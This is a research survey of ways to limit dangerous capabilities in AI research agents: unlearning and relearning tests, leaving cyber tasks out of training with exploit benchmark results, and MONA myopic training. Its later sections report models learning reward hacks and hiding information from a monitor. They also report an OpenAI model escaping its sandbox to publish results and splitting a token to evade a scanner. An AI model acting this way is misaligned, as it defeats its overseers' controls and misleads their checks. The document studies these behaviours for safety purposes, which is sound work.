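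After this training, almost any hazardous question produces the same meaningless activations at that layer. Dang and colleagues show that the model then becomes less confident about the next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. They also find that the method works poorly at middle and later layers, where a fixed c may be too small relative to the activations it must overwrite.

The first results looked good. Li and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method, which took its direction from the difference between the model's activations for "novice" and "expert" prompts. For a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. An automated jailbreak search got answers from an untreated 34-billion-weight model in under 50 steps, but got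 only gibberish from the treated version after 2,500. But the treated model had also lost introductory virology and computer security, and a research agent may need to know computer security.

### Why later studies found the knowledge still there

The standard test can't distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that merely withholds it, because both fail. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell them apart. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the held-out fifth. Any large improvement on the held-out facts must therefore come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

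Deeb and Roger measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

They tried RMU and two other methods, mainly on a model with 8 billion weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% every time. This slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, random guessing would still give a recovery rate of 31%, though that is far below 88%. In one test with RMU, they made the unlearning so strong that the model's accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten facts.

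When the team instead tested invented birthdays, which they had taught the model shortly before unlearning, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Researchers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining, which is mostly what developers want to remove.

RMU's design suggests why so much knowledge survives. Li and colleagues found that changing only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Retraining may only need to undo the scrambling. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reaches a similar conclusion about a model treated with RMU. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), cites work that found existing unlearning methods about as easy to reverse as refusal training.

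The knowledge can return even without an attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* found that training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly wore off the effect of circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that trains a model to process hazardous text completely differently from before. Models with filtered pretraining data still lacked the knowledge after the same training. This matters for capability shaping because a developer will probably keep training the model to make it a better researcher. Unlearning should come after that training where possible, and the developer has to repeat the tests after every later change.

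### Teaching a fresh model from the unlearned one

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to separate what a model does from what its weights contain.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's outputs almost perfectly in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean again, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. All three had behaved almost identically before this retraining, so tests of their ordinary answers could not have revealed the difference in how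 quickly they would learn Korean.

A developer won't normally have a model that never learned the hazardous subject, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher instead. The unlearned model's outputs show little of the knowledge still in its weights, so a fresh student trained on them mostly fails to pick it up. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as models trained on perfectly filtered data. Distillation helped less when the teacher was poor, as with RMU in an arithmetic experiment that aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

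Training a student from random weights costs a lot, so the team also tried resetting the unlearned model only partly:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

Here α, unlike the α in RMU's loss, sets how much of the old model to erase, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. The damaged model then learns from an undamaged copy of the unlearned model, the teacher, until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material or has gone through the training text once. Erasing more made relearning slower but required more distillation. The amount of noise mattered much less.

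At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text. That figure for compute excludes the original model's training, so the total is higher than if the developer had filtered the data from the start. The comparison also measures compute in training steps, which understates what distillation uses because each step runs the teacher as well as the student. The method is most attractive to a company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, since it can do the unlearning first with little extra compute.

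The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. The model then relearned both biology and cyber knowledge more slowly, but its general knowledge scores fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they distilled too little, since the text they used amounted to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. That is plausible, but confirming it would take a much longer run.

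*DUET* (2026) also combines unlearning with distillation. Its teacher is a model instructed to withhold a subject, in this case Harry Potter. When a prompt told each model to ignore earlier instructions, the teacher's score on the forbidden questions rose from 4.5 to 37.6, but the student's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. Distillation can therefore make a behaviour resist a simple prompt. As Lee and colleagues' bilingual model illustrates, though, such a result is little evidence of what retraining would recover.

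Other recent methods are designed to make unlearning harder to reverse. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a standard method on WMDP's biology material, using a score that is higher when less knowledge returns. The score was 0.74 after unlearning and fell to 0.37 after retraining on 60 examples. With the new method added, it was still 0.64 after the same retraining. This is a real improvement, but retraining on 60 examples is a far lighter test than the 305 million tokens of retraining that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood.

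### Direct questions and multi-step tasks

A developer can start by asking the model about the removed subject, which is the easiest check. The questions should come in several formats and include attempts to get past a refusal, because unlearning sometimes suppresses the answer to one wording of a question but not another. The developer should test general ability at the same time. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a model whose general performance has collapsed doesn't count as robust, however little hazardous knowledge it shows.

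*K-Bench* (2026) tests thirteen unlearning methods in models deployed as agents. According to the paper, methods that change the weights generally rely on the assumption that answers to held-out questions are a good enough sign of what knowledge remains. This assumption is doubtful for agents working on multi-step tasks. An agent may fail to name a technique when asked but apply it while working through a longer problem, or it may try several approaches and recognise the right one from its result.

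This check can be done safely with harmless tasks in place of the dangerous one, such as finding a mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure. The developer gives the same tasks and tools to the treated model, the original model, and if possible a similar model that never learned the subject. If the treated model does clearly better than the model that never learned the subject, some knowledge remains. Equal scores are weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, since a model can underperform on purpose.

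### Measuring how much retraining it takes

In a relearning test, the developer retrains the model on the removed subject in a secure setting and measures how quickly the ability returns. Deeb and Roger identify the main weakness of such tests as the lack of a baseline. If an ability returns after a certain number of training steps, that number alone doesn't show whether the model remembered the subject or learned it afresh. A model of the same size and general ability that never encountered the subject can provide the baseline:

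relearning ratio = training the treated model needs to reach a target score ÷ training the never-taught model needs to reach the same score

As an invented example, suppose a model scored 70% on hazardous questions before unlearning, and the developer sets a retraining target of 60%. The never-taught model reaches 60% after 80 million tokens of retraining. The unlearned model needs 2 million, so its ratio is 2 ÷ 80 = 0.025, and most of the knowledge was probably still there. A distilled version needs 56 million, for a ratio of 0.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the treated model had no head start over the never-taught one.

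The result depends on how well the retraining works, so Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and used the one that recovered the most knowledge. A developer should do the same, and should be suspicious of a ratio well above 1, because some methods make a model harder to retrain in general. Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge from one such model by trying a wider range of training settings.

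*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a related measure of resistance to relearning. It found that some models that scored well on ordinary unlearning metrics were more vulnerable to relearning than others.

The most expensive part is the never-taught model, which requires its own pretraining run. A developer could estimate the ratio on a smaller pair of models, though the large model may behave differently. Skills are also harder to test than facts. Deeb and Roger's method needs facts that reveal nothing about one another, and they say they could not divide a skill such as coding into independent parts like these. A developer can still calculate a relearning ratio for cyber skill, but the retraining may teach the model things it never knew, which makes it harder to tell what remained after the removal.

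### Giving the model the missing facts

The last check is to put the missing facts in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* did this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. A non-expert would find the questions hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well with the abstract, much like the unfiltered model, so they could still use the facts they had lost when given them.

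The questions were fairly easy because each answer was in the text supplied. The results show that a filtered model can extract a fact about a dangerous subject, but combining a dozen papers into a plan that works is much harder. A stricter test would supply several harmless documents and check whether the model could connect them. A model built for research would presumably do much better at that than the small models in this study.

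Unlike filtered models, models that had undergone circuit breaking had trouble answering even when given the abstract. Combining the two methods gave the best protection across most attacks, but no model resisted an attack that combined retraining with supplied text. Outsiders cannot retrain a model if the developer keeps its weights secure. However, an alignment research agent may spend much of its time training other models, so the developer must ensure it cannot train a copy of itself, or another capable model, on hazardous material.

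### Looking up or rediscovering what was removed

These results lead to a more general objection, which is that removing knowledge achieves less as a model gets better at research. A model that is a strong researcher can look up the missing material, ask someone, or work it out from what it still knows.

This could happen even if removal worked perfectly. A later model might learn so efficiently that it needs only 500,000 tokens to reach the target, whether or not it ever knew the subject. Its relearning ratio would still be 1, but retraining it would take 1/160 as many tokens as in the example above. Developers should therefore record the absolute amount of training as well as the ratio, and track both across model generations.

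How fast a model might recover removed subjects depends partly on whether a system trusted with all safety work must learn from few examples as efficiently as top experts. If it must, it could also recover those subjects from very little material. Greenblatt and Stastny leave the question open in Redwood Research's post, but they tentatively think such efficiency isn't necessary. In that case, a useful research model could remain slow to learn subjects where it has nothing to read.

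Speed makes it easier for a model to rediscover knowledge that was removed. By one estimate, AI systems no more capable than top human experts might run over 30 times faster than people, so reasoning that would take an expert a year would take about 12 days. This matters most for cyber knowledge, because a model can test an exploit on a computer as quickly as it can write one. Rediscovering how to make a pathogen more dangerous would probably require experiments on living material, which faster thinking doesn't speed up.

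Removal can be useful without being permanent, because developers want it to hold only while models of a certain strength do supervised research. Greenblatt and Stastny would hand work over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, partly because weaker systems are easier to control. Removal is also most likely to hold in such systems. Even a model that could recover the knowledge would need time and computation to do so. An interpretability project doesn't require reading about pathogens or testing exploits, so a monitor has a good chance of noticing either activity, provided that the model can't disguise it as part of its assignment.

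Controlling what a model can look up also helps. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company could keep hazardous material in a separate database and let its models consult it only when working for trusted users. An alignment team could limit access to the few people building biological safeguards. The study also notes that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could usually have found it the same way, so the model adds little. This is some reassurance about misuse, but none about a misaligned model, which could search without a human's help.

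These studies have not measured how quickly removal loses its value as models improve, and their relearning tests mostly used models with 8 billion weights or fewer. At some point, developers would also no longer want to remove the knowledge. Greenblatt and Stastny expect systems that take over nearly all work on AI risk to deal with outside threats too, including by defending against biological weapons. Such a system would need much of the knowledge that a supervised research assistant can do without.

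## Leaving dangerous tasks out of later training

After pretraining, a developer chooses the tasks for a model's reinforcement learning. Leaving out dangerous tasks at this stage doesn't remove any knowledge the model gained earlier. Its pretraining data may have included a great deal about software flaws, but reinforcement learning never rewards it for exploiting one. Anthropic has trained several Claude models this way.

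### Why practice matters

Reinforcement learning strengthens abilities that a model already has in a weak form. In a common version of the method, the model attempts each task many times, and each attempt changes the weights as follows:

change in weights = learning rate × (attempt's score − average score) × direction that makes the attempt more likely

If every attempt at a task fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. So practice can make the model reliable at the task only if pretraining has already enabled it to succeed occasionally.

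Withholding practice should weaken a model more on long tasks than on short ones, because reliability matters most in long tasks. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a pretrained model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 11% of its attempts (0.8 to the tenth power). If practice raises the success rate for each step to 97%, the model will finish about 74%. On a one-step task, the same improvement only takes the model from 80% to 97%.

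Building a working exploit usually takes more steps than finding a flaw. Leaving cyber tasks out of later training might therefore weaken a model's ability to develop exploits while preserving its ability to find flaws, which a research agent needs for debugging and reviewing code. Leaving these tasks out also takes little work, because it requires no new pretraining run and a list of training tasks is much easier to check than hundreds of millions of documents.

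The protection could fail because ordinary coding practice also makes the model more reliable at each step of an attack. If that practice raises the success rate per step from 80% to 90%, the model will finish 35% of its ten-step attempts, and at 95% it will finish 60%, without having practised an attack.

A model can also get unplanned practice at dangerous tasks. If it can score well on a coding task by getting round a restriction in its test environment, training will reward it for doing so. A developer who wants to omit cyber tasks therefore has to look for these loopholes as well as remove the tasks labelled as security work.

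### The Claude models trained without cyber tasks

Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to its most capable models, the Mythos models. In April 2026, shortly after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, it released the less capable Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, but its announcement did not describe the method or report a measured effect. The company also said that Opus 4.7 was less advanced at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview was more capable in general, so this comparison does not show whether the efforts worked.

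Anthropic was more specific about later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, states that Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published with the model.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, says the same about that model. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had also taken this approach with Claude Opus 4.8.

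*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Anthropic as intentionally keeping cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, which is a stronger claim than not deliberately training on them. Some security work may have remained, because ordinary coding tasks can include it, such as repairing a flaw. The Opus 5 card's description of the training data doesn't mention removing security text, so the model probably learned a good deal about security in pretraining.

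It is unclear whether Anthropic continued the practice with Claude Opus 5.5. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites security teams to apply for "advanced cyber capabilities" on several models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. If approved users can unlock these capabilities, Anthropic is relying on access controls for these models, regardless of what it left out of their training.

### What the Opus 5 tests measured

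Anthropic ran its own cyber tests on Opus 5 with the safeguards off, so the results reflect what the model could do rather than what it would agree to do. The tests cover different parts of an attack:

- OSS-Fuzz gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model must find a flaw without hints and then develop it towards an exploit. Any score above zero means it found a flaw, and the top score means it found a path to a working exploit.
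- Firefox 147 starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found in an old version of the browser. The model must choose one and build a working exploit.
- ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and counts how many of 16 milestones it reaches on the way to a full exploit.
- ExploitGym also tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, using 869 flaws in a wider range of software.
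- CyScenarioBench simulates whole operations in which the model must plan, follow constraints and recover from mistakes.

The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor and the Mythos models. The Mythos Preview figures come from Anthropic's earlier card for Opus 4.8, and the Mythos 5.1 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

| Model | OSS-Fuzz targets where it found a flaw | OSS-Fuzz targets with the top score | Firefox attempts that produced a working exploit | Average ExploitBench milestones (of 16) |
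|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 8.8% | 5.56 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% | 10.14 |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% | 9.90 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% | 10.80 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% | 12.61 |

Opus 5 found flaws in OSS-Fuzz at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5, but it reached the top score on 4 targets while Mythos 5 reached it on 13. These counts are small enough that, if the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 20. The Firefox test is stronger evidence of a gap, because Opus 5 built working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221.

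Anthropic's card also describes Opus 5 as nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws in the Firefox test, because Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. But that test supplies the models with crashes, so its partial scores measure an early stage of exploit development. Only OSS-Fuzz tests whether the models can find flaws unaided.

On ExploitBench, Opus 5 built 99 full exploits in 410 runs and Mythos 5 built 132. On CyScenarioBench, Opus 5 solved 33.7% of the challenges, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 47.0% for Mythos 5. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that on ExploitGym, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours but fell behind when they had six. This is consistent with Opus 5 lacking the reliability to finish the longest exploits. The ExploitGym scores need some caution because each model judged whether its own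 exploits used the intended flaw.

### A gap that did not extend to networks

AISI found much less difference. It gave an early version of Opus 5 three simulated computer networks to attack. On the first, which represents a company's network, the model completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts, a rate comparable to those of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a similar network with some basic defences, it got one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It did not finish the third, an industrial control system that only Mythos Preview has completed.

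AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had gained access, and that the Mythos models were similarly capable. The test networks were small and had nobody defending them. They also had common weaknesses, such as outdated software, so a model could progress without much of the exploit development that the other tests require.

Building exploits and breaking into networks both belong in the forget set, but leaving cyber tasks out of later training may weaken one far more than the other. A research assistant like Opus 5 might struggle to write a new exploit for a well-made sandbox but still be able to move through a poorly secured internal network. Its developer would have to secure that network rather than rely on the model's weakness.

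Models did not stay weak at exploit development for long either. Anthropic reportedly left cyber training out of both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, yet the number of working Firefox exploits rose from 22 for Opus 4.8 to 131 for Opus 5. Within four months of Mythos Preview's announcement, Opus 5 also slightly exceeded it on ExploitBench, though it remained behind on Firefox. Anthropic evidently did not consider leaving out the training sufficient protection, since it put nearly the same blocking classifiers on Opus 5 as on Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5. The main difference was that it allowed Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code.

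### Other explanations for the gap

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weakness at exploitation as deliberate. The published figures are not enough to show that leaving exploitation tasks out of later training caused it, mainly because the models may differ in size and in other training. Anthropic does not disclose Opus 5's number of weights, architecture or training methods. Opus 5 is cheaper than Fable 5, so it may well be smaller, and a smaller model could be worse at long, difficult exploits whatever tasks it was trained on.

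It is also unclear whether Anthropic trained the Mythos models on cyber tasks. It reportedly did not train Mythos Preview on them. If the same is true of Mythos 5, leaving those tasks out of training cannot explain the difference between the two models.

A rough calculation shows how much of the rise in exploit-building success general capability alone could explain. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's general capability index, Opus 4.7 scores 154.1, Opus 4.8 scores 155.5 and Mythos Preview scores 158.3. Under the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. Opus 4.7 built a working Firefox exploit in 1.2% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so the odds rose about eightfold over 1.4 points. Mythos Preview scores another 2.8 points higher, which would mean two more eightfold increases and a success rate of about 86%. Its actual rate was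 70.8%.

On these figures, general capability is enough to explain the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The estimate is uncertain, because Opus 4.7 succeeded only three times and Anthropic calculated the index scores from just 11 evaluations. Anthropic also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber ability, which may have exaggerated the improvement from one Opus model to the next.

General capability explains less of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic considers the two comparable on many general evaluations and in AI research and development. They were also comparable on automated biology tests, although Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in biology. Opus 5 keeps up in most areas but lags in exploit development, which looks more like a specific weakness. It is therefore the nearest real example of the profile that capability shaping aims for, whether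 or not the omission produced it.

Scores for finding flaws may have a ceiling that hides differences between models. Mythos 5.1 is stronger than Mythos 5, but both found flaws in about 80% of OSS-Fuzz targets. The remaining targets may be too hard for any of these models, or may have faults that prevent success. Opus 5 might also fall behind at finding flaws on a harder set of targets, and the split between finding and exploiting would then be smaller than it looks.

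Sonnet 5 scored 52.7% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, down from 65.2% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. But it did better than Sonnet 4.6 at finding new flaws and reached more ExploitBench milestones. Sonnet 4.6 may have been trained on tasks similar to CyberGym's while Sonnet 5 was not, which could explain a drop on that test alone, but Sonnet 4.6's training tasks are not public.

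### Isolating the effect

To find out what omission does, a developer needs two models that are alike except for the omitted tasks:

1. Start with two copies of the same pretrained model.
2. Give both the same later training, except that one copy practises cyber tasks and the other spends the same amount of computation on harmless coding tasks of similar difficulty.
3. Test both copies on finding flaws, building exploits, attacking simulated networks and doing alignment research.
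4. Repeat the experiment several times, since reinforcement learning can give different results from one run to the next.

The effect and the cost are then simple differences:

effect of omission = cyber score with the tasks − cyber score without them

cost of omission = research score with the tasks − research score without them

Replacing the dangerous tasks with difficult programming tasks might build much of the same skill through transfer, while mathematics or writing tasks might build less of it but also leave the model a weaker engineer. Training a third copy of the model on mathematics or writing tasks would show which replacement better limits the dangerous skill while preserving engineering ability.

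To measure the delay directly, the developer could also take the copy trained without cyber tasks, keep training it on ordinary coding, and record how long it takes to reach the other copy's original exploit score. Training it on the omitted tasks afterwards would show how quickly someone with the weights could close the gap. The model might need little practice, because leaving out the tasks doesn't remove what it learned in pretraining.

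Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar unrestricted version comes close to this design. Because the two versions were similar, a difference in size is less likely to explain the restricted model's lower score than it is with Anthropic's models. But Moonshot removed cyber text as well as vulnerability-research tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of omitting the tasks.

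OpenAI takes a different approach, with a model dedicated to cybersecurity. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, slightly above 83.8% for Mythos 5. A specialist model could in principle let a developer leave cyber practice out of its other models' training. An alignment team would then use the specialist to test sandboxes and a model with weaker cyber skills for the rest of its research. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.5, does not appear to fit that pattern, since Epoch found it about three months ahead of the cyber trend.

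## Training on short tasks and short-sighted rewards

A developer can also use later training to limit a model's long-horizon agency, in two ways that are easy to confuse. Training a model only on short tasks is meant to leave it unable to carry out long projects. Myopic training rewards each step only for its near effects or for a human's judgement of it, so the model gains nothing in training by setting up later rewards.

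A model can lack the ability to complete long tasks or the incentive to pursue distant effects without lacking both. One trained on short tasks may still plan for distant effects but lose track of its plan after an hour. A myopically trained model may work competently for a week if its overseer approved each step that kept the work on course. Only the lack of ability counts as capability shaping in the strict sense, and a developer can test for it by giving the model long tasks. The model's incentives are harder to observe because they depend on how training assigned the rewards.

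### Ordinary and myopic objectives

In reinforcement learning, a model takes a series of actions, and each action may earn a reward. At step i, ordinary training favours the action with the highest expected value of:

r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + … and so on to the last step

Here r(i) is the reward for step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training keeps only r(i), which is the same as setting γ to 0.

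Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of them it passes. Thorough tests earn 0.9, but the model's program passes only 60% of them. Trivial tests earn 0.8, and the program passes them all. With γ at 1, ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for thorough tests and 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Myopic training rewards the test-writing step only for the tests' own score, which is 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.8 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write thorough tests.

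Writing trivial tests is a multi-step reward hack because the model gets the reward only by combining several steps.

### Adding an overseer's judgement

A purely myopic model would make a poor researcher, because reading and planning earn nothing when they happen. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, add a second term to the reward. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval:

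reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much a step makes the whole task more likely to succeed. Spending a day cleaning data can earn a high reward if the overseer sees why clean data will help. The model may be able to think of strategies the overseer wouldn't understand, but training doesn't reward it for using them.

The overseer can be a person, a written rule, a model trained on human ratings, or a team that studies the proposal for weeks, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues rank the kinds of oversight from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer approves only steps that they could follow up themselves. In a less restrictive version, the overseer predicts whether the step will help the model, without seeing what the model does next. In the least safe, the overseer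 waits until the task is finished and rates each step by the final result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The paper also proves that MONA finds the best possible strategy when approval is perfect, and that when approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from that point, the model does at least as well as one that copies the expert. So a myopically trained researcher could in principle surpass its overseer. However, the model still has an incentive to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is.

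### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments designed to encourage multi-step hacks. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier steps.

In two environments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model, did tasks with only two steps. One was a programming task like the example above, except that the reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Over ten runs, ordinary training taught the model to write simple tests. The model scored well in training, but its programs did badly on better tests that the team had held back. The MONA models earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. The team had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and believes this affected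 the learning in subtle ways.

In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal the nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the team changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it described the same finances as a cause for concern. A monitoring model that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

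The third environment was a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects the box falling in, but the agent can block the camera and push in two boxes for double the score. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera, while MONA taught it to push in only one box.

A further experiment with the loan task shows why approval must not depend on outcomes. The team had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used that decision to rate the rewritten application. Training was still myopic, but the model again learned to hide the nationality in the application's tone, this time to influence the fixed copy.

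These experiments demonstrate the mechanism well but are weak evidence about research, which can take hundreds of steps. Only the toy grid had more than two steps. The team also built an auction game for two agents, but the agents never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent under ordinary training, so the comparison was inconclusive.

### How good the overseer has to be

In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, gave another reason for the programming result. The team had told the grader to judge only whether the tests were correct, but it probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive ones. Filan pointed out that if trivial and thorough tests earned the same reward, myopic training would not favour either, and the outcome would depend on what the model tended to try first. Lindner agreed in principle but expected the first step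 of a real hack to look at least slightly odd to a human, and so earn slightly less reward. The team did not test a grader that rewarded correctness alone.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the overseer's role in the grid environment. Heath first checked the data that Google DeepMind had released from a version with a neural network. In these data, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. After MONA, it never did so and completed the intended task 99.9% of the time. The check confirmed the published figures, but Heath did not independently repeat the training.

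The original MONA agent received nearly ideal approval, calculated from a strategy that solved the task properly. Heath replaced that approval with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

The absence of hacking means little, because an agent that usually fails rarely has the chance to cheat. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might produce a useful agent or bring the hacking back. Heath did not test the two language-model environments.

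### Short tasks and short-lived workers

Training a model only on short tasks gives less protection than it might seem to, because long projects consist of short steps. As with multi-step cyberattacks, a model that becomes more reliable at each step is much more likely to finish the whole project, even if it has never been trained on a long one.

Developers also have reasons unrelated to safety for rewarding individual steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, explains that a single reward at the end of a task gives less information about each step as the task gets longer. But rewarding steps does not make training myopic. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training also rewarded each step, and the models still learned multi-step hacks because later rewards influenced earlier steps.

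A developer who wants research from a model that is poor at long tasks can divide a project among many fresh copies of the model. Each copy receives a brief, works for perhaps an hour, writes a note for the next copy and stops. Chen and colleagues' agents at Anthropic came close to this, since each attempt began in a new session with a memory file. No copy has to sustain a plan for days, and a human or a monitor can read every note. However, the scaffold limits how long each copy works, so anyone who can change the scaffold can remove the limit.

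### An interpretability study in five steps

Suppose an alignment team wants to know why a model agrees with users who are confidently wrong, and divides the study among five workers, each of whom sees only the previous worker's note and materials.

| Worker | Task | What the worker passes on | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read earlier research and choose a hypothesis | "Look for a component that reacts to the user's confidence" | Two rival explanations, and why A rejected them |
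| B | Write pairs of questions, one from a confident user and one from a hesitant user | 400 pairs | B discarded 90 other pairs because the model's answers to them varied |
| C | Record the network's activity and look for the component | A component in layer 14 that tells the pairs apart | The component also reacts to long questions, and the confident questions are longer |
| D | Switch the component off and measure the effect | Agreement with wrong users falls from 60% to 35% | The model's other answers also got worse |
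| E | Write the report | "A component in layer 14 detects confidence and causes agreement" | |

The conclusion may be wrong. The component might react to the length of a question, and switching it off might simply damage the model. C saw the first problem and D saw the second, but E learned of neither. A single researcher doing the whole study would probably have remembered both and repeated the test with questions of equal length.

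Longer notes would help, especially if they recorded discarded data, rejected ideas and doubts, but later workers would spend more of their hour reading them. The team could also give one worker the complete record and ask it only to look for mistakes, though a full record would restore much of the continuity that dividing the work removed.

Myopic training could also help in this example. If the developer trained all five workers on a reviewer's score for the final report, B would learn to discard pairs that made the result less clear, even if nobody noticed. With MONA, an overseer would rate B's questions before C used them, so B would gain nothing from a clearer result later. The overseer would still need to know about the 90 discarded pairs to judge B's work properly. If the overseer instead rated the questions by letting the other workers finish the study, B would again have a reason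 to influence them, as the model did with the fixed copy in the loan task.

### What persistence led to at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it did things that OpenAI had not anticipated in its existing tests.

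In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen and used the method.

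In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, which its program rejoined when it ran, and openly stated that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Farquhar and colleagues had warned 18 months earlier that ordinary reinforcement learning against a scanner for malicious code could teach an agent to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. OpenAI does not say whether its model had trained against such a scanner, so the resemblance does not show that the reward caused the behaviour.

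OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these failures. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, since a sequence may be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks.

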